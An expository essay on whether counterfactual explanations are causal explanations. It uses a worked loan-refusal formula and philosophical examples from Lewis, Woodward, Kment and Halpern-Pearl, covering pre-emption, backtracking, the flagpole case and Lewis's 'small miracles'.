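# Counterfactual explanation and causal explanation: supposed causes and the direction of reasoning

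## What a counterfactual explanation says, and the directions in which it can be read

A counterfactual explanation describes how an outcome would have differed if something else had been different. An example is "If you had left ten minutes earlier, you would have caught the train." Philosophers have studied such sentences since David Hume's work on causation in the eighteenth century, because they seem closely related to claims about cause and effect. Statisticians use them to define a treatment's effect on a patient as the difference between how the patient fares with the treatment and how the same patient would have fared without it.

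Computer scientists began using counterfactual explanations more recently, to explain the decisions of programs whose workings are too complicated to describe. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace this use to work published in 2014 on a program that flagged websites as adult content. The explanation for a flagged site was a list of words without which the program would not have flagged it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, then proposed that people subject to automated decisions under European data protection law should receive such explanations, for example when they are refused a loan.

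### The terms

Several related terms are easy to confuse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example that can illustrate them all, in which a person takes the bus to work and arrives late.

"I was late because the bus got stuck in traffic" is a causal explanation. It names something that happened and presents the outcome as a result. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can teach designers of AI systems, Miller (2017) quotes the philosopher David Lewis for the general idea that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history.

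"If I had cycled, I would have been on time" is a counterfactual explanation. Logicians call the "if" part of such a sentence the antecedent and the "then" part the consequent. The speaker normally believes the antecedent is false (they did not cycle) but supposes that it is true.

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?" For example, "Because it was raining" answers "Why did you take the bus rather than cycle?" Miller calls what happened the fact and what did not happen the foil. Changing the foil can change the right answer. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may want to know why she did not leave it shut, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door for her, and each question needs its own answer. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), writers on explainable AI (XAI) often use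 "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably. Both involve something that did not happen, but Miller points out that in a counterfactual about causes it is a supposed change in the cause, while in a contrastive question it is another outcome.

If a flood has closed every road, someone might say, "Even if I had cycled, I would still have been late." This is a semifactual, which the philosophers Gundersen and Kallestrup define as a counterfactual whose consequent is true. Here the consequent is true because the speaker was late. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, also treat semifactuals as a subtype of counterfactual, and say that AI researchers have neglected them.

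Finally, "if I cycle tomorrow, I will be on time" is a prefactual. Its outcome is still open, so it does not yet contradict any fact. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, makes the same distinction between reasoning about how the past might have gone and reasoning about what may still happen. This difference matters to anyone who receives a decision. "With a higher income you would have been accepted" concerns a decision the lender has already made, while "with a higher income you will be accepted" is a promise about the lender's future conduct, which fails if the lender changes its rule in the meantime.

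### One refusal, worked both ways

Consider a lender with a very simple rule. It scores each applicant by the formula

score = 0.5 × income + savings

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and it accepts anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 scores 0.5 × 40 + 5 = 25, and the lender refuses.

Wachter and colleagues give a template for explaining such a decision that combines a causal statement with a counterfactual one. The causal statement is that the score came out as it did because the variables had certain values. The counterfactual is that the score would have been different if the variables had had certain other values, with everything else the same. For this applicant the explanation might read: "We refused you because your income was 40 and your savings were 5. If your income had been 50, with the same savings, we would have accepted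 you." The two statements appear side by side, which is one reason readers easily take the second for a restatement of the first.

A forward what-if question specifies a changed input and asks for the outcome. If the income had been 45, the score would have been 22.5 + 5 = 27.5, and the lender would still have refused the loan. This answer is a semifactual, because the outcome stays the same despite the change in income. If the income had been 50, the score would have been 25 + 5 = 30, enough for the loan. Each such question has one answer, because the formula assigns exactly one score to any pair of income and savings.

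An inverse question fixes the wanted outcome and asks which inputs would produce it. What would have taken this applicant to 30?

| Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 25 + 5 = 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| 46 | 7 | 23 + 7 = 30 |

These are three of infinitely many answers. Every pair for which savings equal 30 minus half the income scores exactly 30, and every pair with more of either amount also gets the loan. The rule turns two numbers into one score and the score into a yes or a no, so nobody can work back from a "yes" to a single pair of numbers. Even if the applicant holds savings at 5, any income from 50 upwards would do. A program that prints one answer therefore has to rank the candidates by some measure of closeness or difficulty. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal answer as the one that changes as little as possible, and add that several different answers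 will often help people more.

When more than one change would have reversed a decision, an explanation that gives one of them does not show that this change was necessary. For example, "With an income of 50 you would have been accepted" is true, but a hurried reader may take it to mean "You needed an income of 50", which is false because another 5 in savings would also have been enough.

Excel has tools for reasoning in both directions. Microsoft's *Introduction to What-If Analysis* describes tools that calculate results from input values, and another, Goal Seek, that finds an input that gives a wanted result. In its Goal Seek example, the user knows the loan amount, the term and the monthly payment they can afford, and wants the interest rate. The inverse question has a single answer here because the user has fixed everything except the rate.

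Microsoft puts both kinds of tool under "what-if", and the research literature is also inconsistent in its terms. Shmueli and colleagues define a counterfactual as an if-then statement with an unrealised "if" part. They show that researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, choose the "if" and estimate the "then", whereas those in explainable AI choose the "then" and search for the "if". *Explanation Ontology* (2020), a classification of the explanations that AI systems can offer, is an exception, because it lists a forward question, "What if input A was over 1000?", under counterfactual explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds no single definition of a counterfactual and sets out a range of conditions that different types meet or fail, such as whether the stated change is guaranteed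 to reverse the decision.

### Four meanings of direction

The words "forward" and "backward" also cause confusion, because writers use them for at least four different orders: from cause to effect in the world, from premise to conclusion in someone's reasoning, from input to output in a computation, and from past to future. People rarely separate these orders because they coincide in a simple prediction, but they differ in other cases.

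| Question | Cause to effect | Premise to conclusion | Input to output, if a program does the work | Past or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This patient has an infection. Will a fever follow? | infection → fever | infection → fever | infection → fever | the outcome lies ahead |
| This patient has a fever. Is there an infection? | infection → fever | fever → infection | fever → infection | the outcome has happened |
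| Would an income of 50 be enough? | applicant's figures → decision | figures → decision | figures → decision | either |
| What would be enough? | applicant's figures → decision | decision → figures | decision → figures | either |

Diagnosis shows the difference most clearly. A doctor who reasons from a fever to an infection starts with the effect and ends with the cause, so the reasoning runs against the causal order. The causation does not turn round with it. What the doctor concludes is that the infection produced the fever, and that claim runs the usual way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) has an example in which a counterfactual does this work: if Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have just the symptoms he has now. The sentence goes from cause to effect, yet a speaker can use it to argue from the symptoms that Jones did swallow arsenic. (It also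 shows that the antecedent of a counterfactual need not be false.)

An explanation of a diagnostic program's output can also follow the order of the computation, from features to diagnosis. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) used sentence templates in which certain features are A and B and "because" of this the patient most likely has diagnosis X. The "because" gives the grounds for the diagnosis, not the cause of the disease, and in many cases the disease produced those features. A counterfactual explanation can be misread in the same way. Entering a normal temperature may well change the program's output, but cooling the patient will not clear the infection.

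A sound inference from effect back to cause may still not be a causal explanation. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They ask four questions about Juanita, one of the two women whose cases the plaintiffs singled out. If she has started on the drug, is she likely to develop diabetes? If she has diabetes, did she take the drug? Should she take it? If she took it and developed diabetes, did she develop diabetes because she took it?

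Some invented figures show how the second and the fourth of these differ. Suppose that 100 of 200 women like Juanita take the drug, and that ten of the takers and five of the others develop diabetes. Ten of the 15 women with diabetes took the drug, so a woman with diabetes has a two in three chance of having taken it. This is an inference from effect to possible cause, and Bayes's theorem gives the same result. But it does not show whether the drug made any one of those ten women ill, since five in a hundred develop the disease without it. Dawid and Musio argue that only the question about "because" needs counterfactuals, and that data cannot in general settle it completely. The court found that the plaintiffs had not shown that doses up to 40 mg can cause diabetes. It allowed that the question could be considered for 80 mg, but held that neither of the two women had proved her own case.

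When statisticians distinguish directions, they most often mean the order of time. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) equates questions about the effects of a cause with prospective questions, and questions about the cause of an effect with retrospective ones, because causes come before their effects. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) follows a similar usage in computer science, where a "forward" analysis covers what might happen and a "backward" one begins once the effect has occurred. The order of time does not match the split between forward and inverse questions about the loan. "What if my income had been 50 last March?" is a forward question about the past, since it goes from input to output, while "What will I need by next March?" is an inverse question about the future, since it goes from output to input.

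A reader can also reason backward from the supposition itself, inferring that its causes must have been different too. Philosophers call this backtracking. If the applicant had earned 50, perhaps that would have been because of a better job, which might also have brought larger savings. Wachter and colleagues rule out backtracking for their explanations by holding all other variables constant.

### What is in dispute

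There are good reasons to count counterfactual explanations as causal. Suzy throws a rock, Billy ties his shoes, and a window breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the natural account of why only Suzy's throw was a cause, which is that the window would not have broken without it but would have broken without Billy's shoe-tying. The simplest theory of causation generalises this account, although philosophers now agree that the theory needs repair. The interventionist theory, set out in the encyclopedia's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, requires a causal explanation to show how the outcome would change if someone changed the cause from outside. The lender's formula lets us show this for the refusal.

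There are also reasons to doubt that counterfactual explanations must be causal. Some philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse explanations in mathematics, where nothing causes anything. Wachter and colleagues say that their explanations do not depend on knowing what causes what in the world. They imagine a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" explains his belief, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty.

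On the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of explanation, a derivation of an effect from its cause mirrors the causal influences at work, but a derivation of the cause from the effect does not. This fits the medical case, where a fever is evidence of an infection but does not explain it. The loan case is less clear. The inverse question starts from the wanted decision and arrives at an income of 50, but the applicant then reads "with an income of 50 we would have accepted you", which the forward calculation also supports.

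The dispute has two parts. The first is whether a counterfactual explanation is a kind of causal explanation or a different kind of statement that often happens to be true in the same cases. The second is whether the answer depends on the direction of reading. A sentence read forward, from a supposed income to the decision, may not explain the refusal in the same way as when it is read backward, from the decision the person wanted to the income that would have secured it.

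## Philosophical arguments on whether counterfactual explanation is a kind of causal explanation

Philosophers have given three main answers to this question. Some treat a counterfactual explanation as a causal explanation in which the speaker supposes a different cause. Others treat causal explanation as one kind of counterfactual explanation, alongside non-causal kinds. Still others think that neither is a kind of the other. They hold that people use counterfactuals to find out what caused what, and must already know a good deal about causes to do so.

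### Supposing a different cause

The case for counting counterfactual explanations as causal goes back to Hume, who gave two definitions of a cause as though they were equivalent. In one, a cause is an object followed by another, where similar objects are always followed by similar ones. In the other, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Before Lewis (1973) took up the counterfactual definition in *Causation*, philosophers had mostly worked on the regularity definition.

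Lewis first needed a rule for when a counterfactual is true. He ranked possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone, by their overall similarity to the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. For example, "If I had cycled, I would have been on time" is true when some world where the speaker cycles and arrives on time is more similar to the actual world than any world where they cycle and arrive late, perhaps because of a puncture.

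An event e then depends causally on a separate event c when e would have occurred if c had, and would not have occurred if c had not. If both events occurred, the first condition holds automatically, because the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. Only the second condition, Hume's sentence, needs checking. Lewis applied the same idea to whole ranges of alternatives. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure when each pressure would have produced its own reading. Likewise, for the simple lender from the previous section, each income would have produced its own score with the savings unchanged, so the score depends on the income. "If your income had been 50, your score would have been 30" is one of the counterfactuals that make up this dependence.

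Lewis confined his counterfactual analysis of causation to distinct events because some counterfactuals hold without a causal relation. If the constant in the law of gravitation had been different, the laws of planetary motion would have been different too, but he would not call this dependence causal.

The rest of the argument relies on Lewis's account of explanation. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, an idea Miller takes from him. The causal history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. An explainer gives only the part the listener wants, and the information can be very abstract or even negative. For example, someone who is asked why a CIA man was present when a dignitary dropped dead, and answers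 "just coincidence", is saying that the causal history includes no plot.

A counterfactual explanation meets this undemanding standard. From "If your income had been 50, we would have accepted you", the applicant learns that the refusal depended on the income. Counterfactual explanations also suit contrastive questions as Lewis understands them. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other places, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of them. Similarly, an applicant who asks why the lender refused rather than accepted wants to know what would have been different in the events leading to an acceptance.

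Some designers of AI explanations reason along these lines. In *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe causal explanation as selecting causes to contrast what happened with what the user expected. They say the selected causes also provide a counterfactual explanation of what needs to change for the expected outcome to happen, because manipulating a cause changes its effect. This inference is sound as long as the selected factors really are causes of the outcome the user has in mind. In their medical example, the display suggests that the program diagnosed shock because of low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure. Those are causes of the diagnosis but, as with the fever and the infection, not necessarily of the illness.

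James Woodward's interventionist theory supports the same conclusion in a different way. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, restates the criterion from his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*: X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X changes X in a way that affects Y, if at all, only through X. If an application would be accepted were the lender to reset its income to 50 and leave the savings alone, then income is a cause of the decision, and the counterfactual explanation describes exactly that change to income.

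Woodward also requires a causal explanation to contain a generalisation from which one can derive both the actual outcome and how it would have differed with other starting values. This requirement excludes irrelevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

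A single counterfactual gives much less information than such a generalisation. An applicant with the lender's formula can work out the decision for every income and amount of savings, but one told only about the income of 50 can answer just one what-if question. Woodward measures the depth of an explanation by how many such questions it answers about the same outcome. Newton's law of gravitation explains a falling body more deeply than Galileo's law because it also covers how the fall would have differed if the Earth had had another mass. By this measure, a typical counterfactual explanation is causal but shallow.

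### Explanations that need no causes

If one thing can depend counterfactually on another without causation, as in Lewis's example of the laws of gravitation, then perhaps the dependence is what explains, and causation is only its most familiar source. Reutlinger (2015), in *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Non-Causal Explanations?*, defends this view, which he calls the counterfactual theory of explanation. He argues that all explanations work by revealing how the outcome depends counterfactually on whatever explains it, so causal explanations are a subclass of counterfactual explanations.

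One of Reutlinger's main examples is Leonhard Euler's solution to a puzzle about Königsberg. The city had seven bridges joining four areas of land: an island in the river, the north bank, the south bank and an area to the east. The puzzle was whether anyone could walk through the city and cross every bridge exactly once.

Euler showed that nobody could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. A walker who passes through an area arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, and so uses up its bridges in pairs. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends. A walk has only one start and one end, but all four areas of Königsberg had an odd number of bridges. With one more bridge between the two banks, only two areas would have had an odd number, and the walk would have been possible.

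| Area | Actual number of bridges | With one more bridge between the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Island | 5 | 5 |
| North bank | 3 | 4 |
| South bank | 3 | 4 |
| East | 3 | 3 |

No one could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. If there had been another bridge between the north and south banks, the walk would have been possible, starting on the island and finishing in the east. This counterfactual is true, and it helps to explain why the walk was impossible. But the number of bridges is linked to the possibility of the walk by a mathematical theorem, not by a process.

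Woodward accepts that there are non-causal explanations, and *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (Woodward, 2018) explores several ways of loosening his criteria to admit them. One is to keep requiring answers to what-if questions but not require that the answers concern interventions. This would cover arguments that planets can have stable orbits only because space has three dimensions, since nobody can intervene on the number of dimensions. Another is to allow generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons, which covers the explanation of why nobody can cross all the Königsberg bridges exactly once.

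The bridges also show that being able to change one thing by manipulating another, as the simple version of Woodward's criterion requires, is not enough to make an explanation causal. The city council could have built an eighth bridge, which would have made the walk possible, so the criterion taken literally makes the layout a cause of the impossibility. To avoid this, an interventionist has to add that the link between cause and effect must be contingent, meaning that it could have failed to hold.

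Strevens disputes that Euler's explanation is non-causal. On his account, the mathematics merely represents facts about causal structure. The layout of the bridges helps explain why every attempt fails by limiting where any walker's movements can lead. According to the encyclopedia, this reply is harder to extend to Marc Lange's example of 23 strawberries, which nobody can divide evenly among three children. The obstacle there is that 23 is not divisible by three, which does not look like a fact about how any structure shapes a causal process.

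Lewis developed a different defence using other examples. In one, a collapsing star stops because the laws of physics allow it no more compressed state. This looks like an explanation without a cause, because nothing pushes back against the collapse. Lewis replies that it does give information about the causal history of the stopping, namely that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. In another example, Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. Lewis agrees that this explanation does not describe a causal history, but he says that it explains a general fact rather than an event. The general fact is that something or other protects Walt, and the explanation identifies what does. Lewis could treat the impossibility of a walk in the same way, since it is not an event either. His thesis that all explanation is causal would still hold, but only for particular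 events.

Many of the things people want explained are not events. *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities* (den Boef and van Woudenberg, 2025) discusses explanations from each of history, linguistics, literary theory and archaeology that do not seem to fit a causal theory. The counterfactual theory may not cover all non-causal explanations either. Philosophers say that one fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, much as Walt is immune in virtue of his antibodies. Roski notes that the theory does not seem to cover explanations based on grounding, although Reutlinger has argued that it can.

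### Looking for causes with counterfactuals

Both of these positions define explanation in terms of counterfactuals. Boris Kment, in *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning* (2014), argues that people developed counterfactual thinking to test claims about what explains what. He likens it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two situations that are alike except in one respect. If the outcomes also differ, that respect helps to explain the difference. A gardener can feed one of two similar plants and see which grows taller. A historian who wonders whether an assassination led to a war cannot observe Europe without the assassination, so the historian has to imagine it.

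Such a comparison is useful only if the imagined situation keeps the right things the same, and choosing them takes causal knowledge. In *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, Hoerl, McCormack and Beck describe an example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Someone tosses a coin, it lands heads, and a bystander says, "If I had bet on heads, I would have won." This is true if the bet would not have affected the toss, but it may well be false if the person tossing the coin is a swindler who can control how it lands. Judging whether the sentence is true therefore requires a view about whether the bet would have affected the toss.

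Kment had earlier offered a rule for such cases in *Counterfactuals and Explanation* (2006). An event that happens in both the actual world and an imagined one counts towards their similarity only if it has the same explanation in both. If the toss is honest, the coin lands heads for the same reasons whether or not anyone bets, so the result stays the same. If a swindler responds to bets, the result would have a different explanation, so one cannot assume that the coin would still land heads.

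If this is right, Lewis's project is in trouble, because he wanted to define causation using counterfactuals that do not already depend on causal facts. It is less of a problem for Woodward's theory, which treats intervention as a causal notion and does not claim to reduce causation to anything else. Hoerl and colleagues point out that specifying what counts as an intervention on A takes some causal knowledge, but does not require knowing whether A causes B, which is the fact under investigation.

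On Kment's view, "With an income of 50 we would have accepted you" is evidence that the low income explains the refusal, much as an experimental result would be. The lender, or whoever worked it out, had to know that entering a different income leaves the savings and the scoring rule unchanged. The applicant does not need this causal knowledge. They can take the sentence on trust and learn something about the causes of the decision, just as people learn from experiments they did not run.

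### When a cause makes no difference

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. Suzy's throw caused the breakage, but the window would have broken without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because Suzy's throw breaks the window before Billy's can.

Pre-emption can occur in automated decisions too. Suppose the lender's program first refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and calculates a score only for the others. It refuses an applicant with a missed payment, an income of 40 and savings of 5. The missed payment caused the refusal, and the program never used the income. But "If you had not missed a payment, we would have accepted you" is false, since the program would then have calculated a score of 25 and refused anyway. A true counterfactual explanation has to mention a second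 change as well as the missed payment, such as an income of 50.

This example creates difficulties both for the view that all causal explanations are counterfactual and for the view that all counterfactual explanations are causal. "We refused you because you missed a payment" is a good causal explanation, yet making the payment would not by itself have changed the decision, so causal explanations do not always report simple counterfactual dependence. The true counterfactual also includes the applicant's income, which played no part in producing the refusal but would have led to one if the payment had been made. This information is useful to the applicant, but it goes beyond the causal history of the decision.

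Lewis answered this problem in 1973 by proposing that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them in which each depends on the one before, even if the last does not depend directly on the first. Suppose that Billy is standing ready and will throw only if Suzy does not. The flight of Suzy's rock depends on her throw. The breakage depends on the flight, because if the rock had vanished in mid-air, Suzy would still have thrown, Billy would still have held back, and the window would be intact. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause of the breakage, while Billy is not, since no such chain connects him to the breakage.

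When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window and Suzy's hits first, no chain of dependence connects her throw to the breakage. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the window a moment later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption led Lewis to revise his theory radically. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) replaced the question of whether the effect would have occurred with the question of whether, when and how it would have occurred. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier or with a heavier rock, the window would have broken a little earlier or in a different pattern. Small changes to Billy's throw would have made no such difference.

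One problem with this revision is that nearly everything slightly influences nearly everything else. Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, and so slightly alters the breakage. Lewis could answer that this influence is too small to count, but that makes causation a matter of degree, with no clear point at which there is enough influence.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another route, using structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. For the window, the equations are:

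- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The window breaks if either rock hits.

In 2015 Halpern published a simplified version of their definition, which lets one hold any other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. Billy's rock did not hit the window. If one holds that fixed and supposes that Suzy had not thrown, the window stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If Billy had not thrown, Suzy's rock would still break the window, whatever else one holds at its actual value, so his throw is not a cause. The test also correctly identifies the missed payment as a cause of the loan refusal, because the refusal disappears if one removes the missed payment while holding fixed that the program did not reject the applicant on the score.

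Critics have two main objections. The first is that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model has only the two throws and a rule that the window breaks when either person throws, it can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. The second is that different situations can have the same equations. If two rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, many people would call each throw a cause. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's unpoisoned coffee, few people would say that the antidote caused the person to survive. Yet the equations have the same form, because the window breaks if either person throws, and the coffee drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the two cases alike.

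Halpern and others have responded by adding information about what is normal, so that an ordinary unpoisoned coffee does not count as needing a cause. The modeller then has to supply judgements about normality as well as the equations. This will disappoint anyone who hoped to define causation from scratch, but it matters less to someone who, like Kment, expects counterfactual tests to draw on causal and explanatory knowledge.

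### When the conditional runs backward

Conversely, a counterfactual can seem true but explain nothing. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and later brings a storm. "If the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm" sounds reasonable because we naturally infer that the pressure would have stayed high. But the barometer has no effect on the weather.

Lewis argues against ruling out such cases by requiring causes to come before their effects. The barometer falls before the storm, so the requirement would not exclude its fall as a cause of the storm. The requirement would also rule out in advance any physical theory that allows backward or simultaneous causation, and it would trivialize any attempt to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation.

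Lewis prefers to deny that the storm would not have occurred if the barometer had not fallen. On his view, the pressure would still have fallen, the barometer would have been faulty, and the storm would have arrived. Supposing one broken instrument departs less from what happened than supposing different weather. More generally, his closest world follows actual history until shortly before the supposed event and then departs from it, even if this requires a small violation of natural law, an idea he developed further in 1979.

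Lewis concedes that people do not always interpret counterfactuals in this way. He finds it natural to say that if the reading had been higher, it would have been because the pressure was higher. Since similarity between worlds is vague, he says, more than one interpretation is legitimate, and an analysis of causation needs only one that runs solely from causes to effects. But the theory then needs a reason to choose that interpretation. If the reason is that it matches the direction of causation, Edgington's charge of circularity applies again.

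On an interventionist account, a barometer's reading does not cause the storm, because moving the needle by hand would not change whether the storm comes. If the needle rises because the pressure has risen, the change in the reading is not an intervention, since pressure also affects the storm independently of the reading.

The flagpole case is harder because the backward conditional follows from exact laws. The length of a pole's shadow on level ground equals the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. At 45 degrees the tangent is 1, so a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. If the pole had been 15 metres tall, the shadow would have been 15 metres long. Jäntgen (2021) points out in *Facing asymmetry* that the reverse is equally true if the sun stays where it is. If the shadow had been 15 metres long, the pole would have been 15 metres tall. Yet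 the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse.

Woodward again asks what would happen under interventions. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow. Putting up a barrier that keeps sunlight off the pole changes the shadow but not the pole's height. Nobody has to carry out the experiment, because the sun's daily movement also changes the shadow's length without changing the pole's height.

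This identifies the correct direction, but it takes for granted that interventions have a direction, from the person who intervenes to the thing changed. Woodward acknowledges that the answer will not satisfy anyone puzzled about what causal direction is, so he looks for ordinary features of the world that support it, such as the fact that the pole's height and the sun's angle vary independently. Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, take up his further claim that such patterns of independence are both the basis of causal direction in the world and a means of discovering it. The flagpole example directly supports the more modest claim that independence helps people discover causal direction.

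Direction is a greater problem for the view that explanation consists only of counterfactual dependence. A theory that drops interventions to include the bridges of Königsberg can no longer use them to rule out explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. Adding Lewis's ranking of possible worlds is of limited help. Jäntgen argues that this ranking gives dependence a direction when the counterfactuals concern events, but that it is unclear how it would do so for the facts that figure in many non-causal explanations.

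Her own proposal has two parts. She argues that if the link is mathematical and many different explaining facts would lead to the same result, the dependence already runs only one way. The bridges seem to fit this description. A given layout determines whether the walk is possible, but many layouts make it impossible, so the number of bridges cannot be inferred from the fact that the walk is impossible. For most remaining cases, she introduces a "quasi-intervention", which is meant to serve the same purpose as an intervention without requiring causation. She accepts that some mathematical explanations will then run in both directions, because each value on one side corresponds to exactly one on the other.

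### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that every counterfactual explanation is causal is true only if explanations such as Euler's are causal. Strevens's extended sense of "causal" might cover Euler's explanation of the Königsberg bridges, but the strawberry example remains a good reason to doubt the claim. Extending the word to cover arithmetic as well would leave the claim with little content.

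A narrower claim is much better supported. A true counterfactual explanation reports a causal dependence if the outcome is a particular event, someone could in principle bring about the antecedent from outside, and the link between them is not mathematical or definitional. The counterfactual must be read forward, so that changing the antecedent alters its effects but leaves its causes as they were. Lewis gets this reading from the similarity of worlds, and Woodward gets it from the definition of an intervention. Woodward's version seems safer, since he does not promise to explain causal direction in terms of something else. Even so, the counterfactual may include a factor that was only a backup, as the missed payment showed.

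The reverse claim, that every causal explanation is a counterfactual explanation, fails if it means that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. It becomes more plausible if one may hold other facts fixed when testing whether the outcome depends on the cause, as Halpern and Pearl do. Its defenders must also add a condition that gives the dependence a direction, because otherwise the length of a flagpole's shadow would explain the flagpole's height.

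Someone who accepts Kment's account can agree that counterfactual explanations of decisions and other events convey causal information. The disagreement is over whether our understanding of explanation depends on our understanding of counterfactuals or the reverse. For Kment, we interpret a counterfactual using what we already know about what explains what, and that knowledge gives the counterfactual its direction.

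None of these conditions concerns the order in which a person or program finds the counterfactual. A lender may start from acceptance and search for an income that would produce it. The resulting counterfactual, "If your income had been 50, we would have accepted you", still runs from cause to effect, and an intervention on the income would confirm it. "If we had accepted you, your income would have been 50" runs from effect to cause. It does not explain the applicant's income, and the lender's rule does not make it true, because savings of 10 would also have led to acceptance.

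## What changes when an antecedent is supposed: formal models

A counterfactual read forward changes the antecedent and its effects but leaves its causes as they were. In a deterministic world, where earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, this would break the laws, because the same causes would have produced the same event. As von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) point out in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, if an event had been different, either the laws would have been broken or the background conditions would have been different.

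In an example from Pearl, a court orders an execution, a captain signals to two riflemen, A and B, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. The captain signals if and only if the court gives the order, and each rifleman shoots if and only if the captain signals. Would the prisoner have lived if A had not shot?

If A had not shot, and we keep the court's order and the captain's signal, A must have broken the rule, perhaps by disobeying or because the rifle jammed. B would still have shot, and the prisoner would have died. If we keep the rules instead, the captain must not have signaled, so the court must not have given the order. B would not have shot either, and the prisoner would have lived. Both answers start from the same facts and rules, and the words "if A had not shot" do not settle which is right.

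Physics may turn out not to be deterministic, but the dilemma would still arise for anyone who reasons with a deterministic model.

### Small miracles

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, allows the laws of nature to be broken when an antecedent is supposed. He begins with a difference between past and future. If he were typing different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow, but it is hard to say anything definite about how yesterday would have been different.

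Lewis knew of exceptions. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be as generous as usual and help him.

Lewis accepts both conclusions, each in its own context. Normally we keep the past as it was. Someone who uses the argument in the second half of the story can persuade us to do otherwise for a while, but we soon go back to thinking that Jack would refuse. Phrases like "there would have to have been" signal backtracking. On the normal reading, a counterfactual whose consequent concerns an earlier time than its antecedent is true only if the consequent is actually true.

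Lewis wanted his general theory of similarity between worlds to imply that the closest worlds share our past until shortly before the supposed event. He thought that simply stipulating this would give the right answers in most everyday cases, but he objected that the stipulation does not cover suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and that it rules out backward causation in advance.

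The philosopher Kit Fine had raised a difficulty for that theory. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. We think there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses the button and the signal fails is far more like ours than one devastated by nuclear war, so the theory seems to imply that there would have been no war.

Lewis replied by comparing four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button. A miracle here is an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

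| World | What happens | Miracles | Match with the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | One small | Perfect until shortly before he presses |
| 2 | Nixon presses the button because the past was different | None | Never perfect |
| 3 | As in world 1, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small | Perfect before, approximate afterwards |
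| 4 | As in world 1, but the signal vanishes and so does every trace of what Nixon did | One small, one huge | Perfect except for a short time |

For the ordinary judgement to be correct, world 1 must be the closest. Lewis therefore ranked the respects of similarity as follows:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of perfect match as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small violations of law.
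4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

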